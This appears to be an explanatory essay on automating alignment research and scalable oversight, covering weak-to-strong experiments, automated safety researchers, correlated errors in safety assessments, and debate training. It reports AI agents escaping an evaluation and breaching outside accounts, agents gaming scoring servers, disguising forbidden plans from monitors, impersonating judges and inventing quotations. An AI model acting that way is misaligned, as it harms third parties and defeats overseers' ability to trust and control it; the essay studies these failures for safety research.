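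One model is weak evidence for either side. A setback between two versions is far milder than the sudden leap in ability that worries Soares and Yudkowsky. The press accounts give no rates of deception or overreach, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was. Companies also learn only about the faults their tests catch, so a cancelled release can't show how many faults went undetected in the models they did release.

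OpenAI's recent incidents are stronger evidence about safety. According to Digital Trends, agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. In a separate case, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company stopped the affected training run and paused similar work. OpenAI found the failures and could change its methods afterwards, but by then another company had suffered a break-in, which doesn't happen when a model fails a mathematics test.

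To find out whether measurement is keeping up with capabilities, researchers could sort each model generation's known alignment failures by whether the company found them before or after release, adjusting for how many people use each model and how hard anyone looked for faults. If the share found before release stays high as models become more capable, developers are still getting usable warnings. If more failures appear only after release while pre-release test results improve, the tests are becoming less accurate measures of alignment.

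## Can alignment research be automated if much of it is hard to check?

If AI takes over more and more capabilities research, alignment researchers will fall behind unless AI speeds up their work too. Carlsmith thinks the most dangerous combination is fast, plentiful AI labour on capabilities and slow, scarce human labour on safety. But automating alignment research would make people depend on AI for work whose mistakes can be hard to see and dangerous to discover through experience. In 2026, AI agents outperformed human researchers on some alignment problems that a program can score. Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to the rest of the field.

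### Aligning an AI researcher first

In a 2022 post explaining his optimism, Leike set out his plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. People would build an AI about as good at alignment research as they are, check its work, and have it figure out how to align more capable systems. Leike called this a minimum viable product (MVP), a business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when it formed a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy AI researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

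Carlsmith argues that automating alignment research is at least as promising as having people do all of it. Building an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build the AI researcher, and would then have much faster help with the remaining work. He doesn't assume that people would stop supervising once they had such a system.

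Bowkis and colleagues describe how the plan would work over several generations of AI:

1. Developers build research agents and confirm that they are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. The agents and human researchers study the next generation of agents. They combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming.
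3. If the assessment is good enough, the developers release the new agents, which then help to assess the generation after them.
4. People delegate more of the research each time.

Leike now thinks the first such researcher is in sight, and the subtitle of *Alignment is not solved* describes alignment as a problem that "increasingly looks solvable". During 2025, Claude went from writing little of his team's research code to writing almost all of it. It came to read most of the transcripts, the records of what models did in tests, and could run standard experiments mostly by itself. Leike also points to automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another scores the result. By this measure, which he calls very imperfect, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became much better aligned during 2025. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four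 fake graphs* (2026) also finds that more capable models have been better aligned, but argues that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capabilities. Both assessments predate GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because it was less trustworthy than its predecessor.

Leike acknowledges that his team spent much of 2025 trying to improve AI's performance on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, and he counts automated alignment research as one of these tasks. He still thinks the plan can go ahead, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment. Where models lack research taste, he suggests training them on examples of good choices, or letting them try many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. He says choices requiring taste take up only a very small share of his team's time.

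That last point is a good argument about speed but a weaker one about correctness. If taste takes 5% of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly, research can go 20 times faster. But a wrong decision about which result to believe can take five minutes and spoil a month of sound engineering.

### Three kinds of research

Whether the plan can work depends partly on what alignment research consists of. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

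| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | By whether a clear numerical measure improved | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests |
| Normal science | By experiments, predictions and mathematics, which experts interpret | Finding out how training on insecure code changes a model's other behaviour |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Deciding which future dangers a safety plan must cover |

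Carlsmith's categories depend on how people can check a result, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

He thinks people evaluate normal science fairly well and that much alignment research is normal science. In some ways, alignment researchers are better placed than biologists, because they can inspect every part of a model, change it and rerun the experiment at the speed of a computer. Many of their experiments also need less computing power than capabilities experiments. Conceptual research has a weaker record.

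Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to make the conceptual work easier to check. For example, researchers could take recent results in string theory that a model had not seen in training and ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the model's help. The physicists couldn't judge the work unaided, but the researchers would know the right answers. AI could run many such experiments to find out which methods of supervision work.

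A method that passes tests in string theory might still fail in a subject where experts disagree on the answer. Carlsmith accepts that such tests are harder to run in philosophy or futurism, though he thinks philosophers often agree about whether an argument is good even when they dispute its conclusion. His plan also requires AI only to work as well as the best human experts, not to reach the truth at once, and those experts would also have to rely on thinking and arguing.

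But people often judge research partly by who produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect couldn't invent one. A superintelligence could, so the same alibi from it would prove nothing. Similarly, readers of a colleague's paper assume that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They may not be able to assume this about a model whose training rewarded it for work that people approved of, so they would have to check its research more thoroughly.

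### A weak teacher and a strong student

The best-known automated alignment experiment was on weak-to-strong generalisation, which uses today's models to imitate the problem of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, making many mistakes. Researchers then train a larger model on those labels. They want it to use what it already knows to do better than the small model, instead of copying its mistakes.

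To measure this, researchers use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak teacher's score, *S* is the score of the strong student trained on the teacher's labels, and *C* is the score of the same student trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 and got performance between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

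In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI. The teacher had about 0.5 billion weights and the student about 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned a score. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

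One of their methods uses the student's internal representations to judge whether labels are correct. If examples that the student represents similarly have the same label, the label is probably sound, and if they have different labels, it may be a mistake. The method combines this signal with three others and trains only on the better half of the examples. It reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues say they wouldn't have thought of some of the ideas, but that understanding and checking them took far less time than proposing them would have. This is a small piece of evidence that checking research is easier than doing it.

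The 0.97 probably overstates the achievement. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. They also cheated in ways the researchers had not foreseen. They found the test answers for the examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up. On the coding task, where the student had to predict whether programs were correct, the agents ran the programs to get the answers.

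Results outside the original test were mixed. Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding data, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, where it improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results vanished in production. That is fair only for the one method Anthropic tried there, which was not the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, because they asked it only for a one-word choice between two replies.

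Success with a small teacher may not predict success with human supervisors. A small model makes mistakes because it lacks ability, and a larger model may be able to recognise them. But people's systematic mistakes appear throughout the text that a large model learned to predict, so a student trained on human labels might reproduce them. Calculating a PGR also requires correct answers, both to train the comparison student and to score the result, and nobody has those answers for questions that people can't judge.

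People also helped the agents succeed by giving each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. With these directions, the group improved faster and finished with a higher score than without them. Agents without directions soon settled on a few familiar approaches. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, concludes that choosing research directions was the only meaningful role people still had in this work, and that the real question is when AI will be able to do this well too.

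### Ten failures with benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, partly answered Clark. It tested agents on ten actual failures in models, rather than on an imitation of the alignment problem, and compared the agents with human experts. An earlier agent, which *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described in March, had already reduced measured failures such as sycophancy and some kinds of jailbreak.

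For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of earlier research, propose a training method and write it up as a short paper before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the agent's code for rule-breaking, such as training on test data. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

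A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect score. Its total score was the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%, and a method that made no improvement on one of the benchmarks would score zero.

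| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Agrees to harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect its output | 60% |
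| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The scores are not strictly comparable because the models and benchmarks differ from row to row. Still, the failures that improved least are worrying in a research assistant, since they include telling people what they already believe and hiding doubt.

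The improvements carried over better than those in the weak-to-strong experiment. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the trained models behaved better than the originals in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on only one benchmark, the result did not carry over, so the variety of the tests mattered.

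For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favored the agents because only they could test and revise their methods. Their result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error of three points, the highest-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was.

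Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and 30 without them, and the two sets did about equally well. This weakens Clark's conclusion that people are needed to set the direction, at least for well-studied failures that agents can read about in people's published work.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is closer to the plan of having each generation help align a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve scores on the audit that produced both numbers, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

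Cheating was rarer than in the earlier study. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and in 8 it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. These counts include only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

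### What a score leaves untested

Both studies gave agents a number to improve, so they mostly tested the first of Carlsmith's three kinds of research. Chen and colleagues chose which failures to study partly because progress on them could be measured this way. They consider such work comparatively safe to automate because fixes can be tested on a benchmark instead of being judged by a fallible person.

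That still relies on human judgement, but at an earlier stage. People decided which behaviours count as deception, which benchmarks measure them and how much damage to a model's other abilities was acceptable. If a deception benchmark misses the kind of deception that matters, a method can close the whole gap without removing the danger. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. AI may not be ready to design them, since METR's staff found no use for any of the tests of AI ability that models designed for them.

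Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models. The experiments show whether agents can reduce a failure that people have already described, but not whether they could find one that nobody has described. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether their fixes survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could teach a model to cheat or flatter again. Harder failures might appear only during work that lasts for days, and an agent that can test hundreds of ideas in 30-minute runs could then test far fewer.

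Neither study asked agents to interpret a body of evidence and decide what it means for a new model. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more open-ended research questions, the agents did the engineering well, but the original authors rejected their conclusions. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to build an AI alignment researcher without major conceptual advances. He still regards deciding that it is safe to use as partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

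### How honest research can produce a false assessment

Bowkis and colleagues focus on that last step. The plan could fail because agents sabotage the research or because nobody finds a way to align the next model, but they set both possibilities aside. They argue that even if the agents are honest and the research appears to succeed, developers could still end up confident in a model that is scheming.

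The first way this could happen is through errors in individual studies. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no human colleague would make them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers also have less time for each study as the number of studies grows.

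The second way doesn't require a mistake in any study. Suppose that ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the new model is safe as if it is scheming, with a probability of 0.9 against 0.3. Suppose also that before reading them we thought the two possibilities equally likely. If the papers are independent, we can multiply their evidence:

3¹⁰ = 59,049

The odds that the model is safe are then about 59,000 to 1.

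Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a flaw that gives each one a 0.9 chance of a favourable result whether or not the model is safe. They might all rely on the same theory of how models behave, or on tests that a scheming model can recognise. If the model is safe, the chance of ten favourable results is still 0.9¹⁰. If it is scheming, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰, which is almost exactly a tenth as large. The odds that the model is safe fall to about 10 to 1, and the chance that it is scheming rises from about 1 in 59,000 to 1 in 11.

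More papers barely help. With *n* papers, the odds are 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/3*ⁿ*), which gives:

| Number of papers | Odds if independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The odds cannot exceed 10 to 1, however many papers the agents write. To raise that limit, researchers would have to reduce the chance of a shared flaw. If the chance were 1%, the limit would be 100 to 1. Researchers can't get that probability from any paper, and estimating it is itself a fuzzy task on which they may share the same blind spot.

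The example depends on a flaw that produces reassuring results. If the flaw instead made every result a coin toss, ten favourable results in a row would put the odds at about 3,000 to 1 that the flaw was absent. So the dangerous flaws are the ones that make a scheming model look safe. Work that people select and reward for showing low risk may be especially prone to them.

The plan also repeats the risk of a wrong assessment in each generation. If five assessments each had 10 to 1 odds of being right, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that all five were right would be (10/11)⁵, or about 62%. But an early error would make later ones more likely, since the agents it wrongly cleared would help to assess the next ones.

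Bowkis and colleagues make an argument about how correlated AI research is but don't measure it. Anthropic's experiments provide some indirect evidence. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods that agents proposed used the same basic approach, drawn from one well-known paper, and on power seeking 95% used closely related approaches. The agents, the monitor that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Similar methods needn't contain the same mistakes, and several independent, human-built benchmarks confirmed the gains. An overall safety assessment may not have such independent checks.

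Human researchers share assumptions too, as the history of the aether shows, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that assessments by people would also contain hidden errors. They claim that automation makes these errors more common and harder to find. Even if they are right, developers in a hurry may be choosing between a flawed automated assessment and a much less thorough human one. The example gives them a reason not to treat a large number of automated studies as equally strong evidence.

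### Would people catch the shared errors?

Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's four authors, had raised the problem with Leike before the paper appeared, in the comments under *Alignment is not solved*. He shared Leike's optimism that AI would soon speed up alignment research, but thought Leike worried too much about whether models have enough research taste. He considered correlated mistakes the more serious obstacle, and made three points.

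The first was about science as a whole. Pfau argued that we can trust human science even though individual scientists often judge badly, because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, this mutual correction would stop working. Leike agreed that this was a concern. He expected a period in which AI did more and more of the work while people still evaluated the important results, and thought this would let researchers notice correlated errors and change the agents' instructions to avoid them.

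His answer covers errors that people can recognise once they look, but not the ones that most concern Bowkis and colleagues, which people also make or can't see. The volume of work also limits how much people can look at. The agents in the August study produced more methods than anyone could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues required a short paper for each.

Pfau also argued that fuzzy judgement can't be separated from the rest of the work. An agent coding an experiment decides what to plot, which patterns to mention and how to organise the code so others can follow it. If every part of the work involves such judgement, people can't check only the fuzzy parts and trust the rest. Leike replied that most of these decisions don't matter much. He also said that getting better performance from models on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points, and that he would like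 more people to work on it.

Leike is probably right that most choices about plots are harmless, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones aren't. In the weak-to-strong experiment, a seemingly minor decision to allow unlimited submissions let the agents work out test answers, and the researchers learned this only from what the agents did. They could detect the problem because the task had correct answers to compare with. A poor choice about which results to report in a safety assessment might not be detectable in this way.

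Finally, Pfau expected judgement to become less reliable as models improve. Much human writing now links checkable work with related judgement. Mathematicians, for example, publish proofs with explanations of what they mean, and a model can learn from both. Once models work beyond what people can do, there will be fewer such examples, and training will depend more on people's preferences, which are less reliable. Leike replied that a human-level researcher doesn't need to generalise far beyond people, so developers can collect the data they need from alignment researchers. He said it was unclear how to go much further, but that the automated researcher would have to work that out.

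Collecting data from alignment researchers may be harder than this suggests, because they often disagree, as they did over the research proposals in the *TASTE* study. Developers could still train a model to imitate particular researchers, but they would have to decide which ones to trust.

Pfau said he was less worried about models with poor taste than about models with good taste that nobody can explain. An agent that produces several papers' worth of work in a week would soon see more experiments than most people see in a career, and might develop a sense of what is worth trying that it couldn't put into words. Experienced scientists have the same difficulty. Developers would have to either let this taste steer the research or give up some of the speed that made automation attractive. Wen and colleagues also expect agents to develop hard-to-verify ideas if developers reward them only for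 results, and suggest training agents to keep their work understandable. So far they have been able to follow everything their agents proposed.

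## What should oversight researchers work on?

What oversight researchers should work on depends partly on what AI companies will do anyway. A company that sells legal or business advice has good reason to make its models better at giving it, even though no program can score the advice. If commercial pressure is enough to make models good at such hard-to-verify tasks, a safety researcher who spends two years teaching models to write better reports may add little.

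Researchers who think hard-to-verify tasks are the bottleneck should work on the ones companies will neglect. Customers reward quality they can recognise, so they put little useful pressure on companies to improve at tasks that people judge badly or where the decisive test is too dangerous to run. For example, customers can't check whether a model's good behaviour in today's tests is evidence that a more capable successor will behave well.

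Leike's experience suggests that commercial pressure may not be enough to get good fuzzy work out of models. His team at Anthropic made little progress on fuzzy tasks in 2025, although the company had strong commercial reasons to want it. If companies can't solve the problem by themselves, it becomes a safety task, because automated alignment research depends on good fuzzy work. But success would also speed up capabilities research, since a model that chooses safety experiments well can probably choose other experiments well.

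Researchers who expect the gap to close by itself should care most about when it will close. People who hand judgement over to AI too early will act on bad decisions, and those who wait too long will fall behind capabilities researchers who didn't wait. Finding the right moment requires tests that can detect gradual improvement in AI judgement.

Better scalable oversight would help whichever of these views is right. It could improve decisions that people make badly, provide training scores for fuzzy work and show when a model's judgement is good enough to rely on. So it is a sensible choice for a researcher who is unsure which view to accept, provided the methods work.

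### How critiques, debate and decomposition work

In the simplest method, an AI critic lists the faults in a piece of work, and a person or an AI judge decides which are real. This relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find, but some are still hard to confirm. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike discusses a bug that a critic can demonstrate only with a complicated test, so the judge needs a second assistant to look for mistakes in the test. He worries that an assistant may learn to tell which tasks people can check and do whatever it likes on the rest. Critics can also mislead without making anything up. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that a detailed AI critique can cover the evidence broadly while influencing which issues human supervisors look at.

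Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The hope is that lying loses, because the opponent can point to the false step. Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten. Checking the whole argument would mean checking 1,000 claims at the bottom level. In a debate, the opponent picks the claim it considers weakest at each level, so the judge has to check only one of the 1,000.

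Decomposition means breaking a hard question into easier ones, answering each and combining the answers. To summarise a long book, for example, a model can summarise each chapter and then summarise the summaries. In iterated amplification, developers use such combined answers as a training signal for the hard question, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains. Unlike debate, decomposition needs an answer to every part. It can also fail when the parts are poorly specified or lose their context, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). A chapter summary might leave out a detail that matters in the last chapter. For tasks that don't split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervisors by expertise instead. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often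 say that it isn't the heart.

### When help makes judges more accurate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Some judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, others talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

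| Judge | Help | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| People, with weighted voting | Debate | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 78.9 |

Debate helped people, but the single adviser didn't. The percentages for debate match 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after. That improvement is statistically significant, but the final score is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction carried over to a related question. Accuracy there rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance.

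The results for AI judges were mixed, and putting several of them on a panel didn't significantly help. When the panel members were alike, minorities that were right abandoned their answer more often than minorities that were wrong corrected theirs. The opposite was true on diverse panels.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The study paired strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. The strong model defended its own answer, either alone or against a critic who was free to agree. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

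The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong answers, which is especially useful in training, where every accepted wrong answer earns a reward. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Because the evidence covers five pairings, the rule is a plausible hypothesis. Testing whether a critic is better than a judge also requires known answers, and people need the rule least when they already have those answers.

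In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system rate 1,918 AI-written sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people 80.6%. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%). Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged those sentences instead of the AI, and to 91.3% when they also saw the evidence the AI had found, without its conclusions.

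The kind of help mattered. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they too often followed the AI when it was wrong. Showing them two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, made no significant difference. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than giving them no help.

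In both Elasky's and Jain's experiments, help was less useful when the judge had less to learn from the helper. This is encouraging for supervising much more capable AI, where the judge will have a lot to learn. But the judge will also be less able to notice when the helper is wrong.

### Training against a critic

Debate's inventors meant it as a training method. The AI judge experiments described earlier show why such a method is needed, since a model trained against a fixed judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure progress.

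Without a critic, the model learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

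The two-point gain is small, but the stability is more valuable because developers have no answer key for deciding when to stop training on a fuzzy task.

The benefit depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long attacks that swayed the judge. Even with the limit, it quibbled over the wording of problems, and against a weaker judge it invented quotations. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, a LessWrong post about a similar experiment, describes a critic that learned to condemn every solution. In longer debates it would first agree with the solution and then denounce it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving.

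Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think a dishonest critic is tolerable because developers discard it after training and keep only the model that writes the solutions. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. But they admit that a word limit might also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. They warn that two AI systems that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so debate training has to start with models that don't collude.

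Experiments that use less compute than training raise a question about why debate works. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* imitates training by sampling many solutions and critiques for each problem, then calculating the result if the model submitted the solution that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but choosing the most damaging critique, as a trained critic would, added almost nothing. A round of rebuttals helped on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

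In a follow-up, Pfau found that most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques, and that searching for the strongest one helped noticeably in only one setting. The theory of debate depends on the opponent finding the fatal flaw. If the benefit comes mainly from averaging, debate is closer to collecting several opinions, which doesn't remove the errors they share. The experiments covered only 28 problems, so a stronger critic might still help on harder ones.

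### Two objections from Bowkis and colleagues

Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, doubt that existing methods can handle the most important alignment tasks. One reason is that breaking a hard question into parts can leave parts that still require judgement. An overall safety assessment might depend on how relevant an experiment on a "model organism" (a model deliberately trained to misbehave) is to the system a developer wants to release. Experts could disagree about that relevance as much as about the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment.

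A slightly easier part may not be enough. Suppose that a person judges the whole question correctly 60% of the time, and that it splits into ten parts. If one mistake spoils the answer and the mistakes are independent, the person has to judge each part correctly 95% of the time just to do as well as before:

0.6^(1/10) ≈ 0.95

Debate avoids some of this by requiring a judgement only on the disputed part. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human mistakes by assuming a limit on how often a check goes wrong, but that limit has to be set for each application. Nobody knows what the limit would be for judging whether an experiment is relevant.

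The other objection is that the answers are hard to put back together. In a mathematical proof, one false step ruins the conclusion, so a critic can win by pointing to it. A safety assessment adds up uncertain evidence. Each piece can be sound, but the conclusion can still be far too confident, as in the example of ten papers that share a hidden flaw. The critic has no single false step to point to and must argue about how the pieces depend on one another, which existing methods don't model.

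Panels of AI judges show how much shared errors matter. For a panel of *K* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a formula in *SLMJury* (2026) implies that the panel is worth this many independent judges:

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between copies of one family of small models on one test. At 0.95, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones. A stronger family had correlations of about 0.7, at which ten judges are equivalent to about 1.4. Mixing different models doesn't always help much. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* scored only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. The judges in each panel all voted on the same question, so the results of different safety experiments may be less correlated. Researchers would have to measure this before relying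 on it.

### Experiments that could show progress

Most of the studies that Bowkis and colleagues propose need a substitute task that is fuzzy and hard for the people being tested but has a known answer. One option is to choose tasks that experts find easy and others find hard, give non-experts a method such as debate, and measure how much closer it brings them to the experts' answers. Carlsmith's plan to test physicists from other specialisms on string theory takes this approach. This approach suits researchers who believe companies will leave hard-to-supervise tasks unsolved, but it can't show whether a method corrects mistakes that the experts share.

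Oversight researchers could test AI agents on finished research projects that postdate the models' training. Some of these projects settled questions that most experts had got wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent a project's meeting notes, drafts and code, asking it to continue the work, and comparing its progress with what people achieved. An agent that takes a different route might still be doing good work, so people would have to judge some cases.

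These records would also let researchers score partial progress. An agent could start from several points in the same project and earn credit for each later step it got right, such as noticing that a result was an artefact or dropping a line of work that later failed. Such a score could show gradual improvement, like the list of requirements in the LessWrong experiment on twelve models. This would be most useful to people who expect the gap to close soon, because they need a trend rather than a single result.

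Another proposal is to test the recombination problem directly by having agents predict events that depend on one another. Suppose five flights from one airport each have a 90% chance of leaving. If whether one leaves is independent of the others, the chance that all five leave is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If only a storm that closes the whole airport can stop them, the chance is 90%. An agent that can't tell these cases apart shouldn't combine the evidence in a safety assessment. These questions have definite answers, so developers could also train agents on them.

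Bowkis and colleagues also want to reduce how much evidence people have to combine. An agent would periodically compress a large body of research into a few new results that people could check thoroughly. Researchers would score the compressed version by how well a second agent could use it to predict the conclusions of the original research. But the score measures agreement with the original conclusions, so if those conclusions share an error, a high-scoring compression will preserve it. Researchers could test for this with another of the proposals, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help.

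Researchers would still need to move from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that on fuzzy tasks, researchers could experiment on smaller models and treat the answers of a more powerful model, kept out of training, as correct. This is practical today, but it can't reveal errors that the powerful model shares with the smaller ones, and nobody can do it for the most capable model in existence.

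### The case for slowing down

Someone could accept all these priorities and still doubt that the work will finish in time. The clearest gain from debate training so far is two points on mathematics problems with known answers, and methods for combining correlated evidence barely exist. AI is already speeding up AI research, and a wrong safety assessment could lead to an irreversible failure. People who find this convincing conclude that companies should slow AI development until evaluation catches up.

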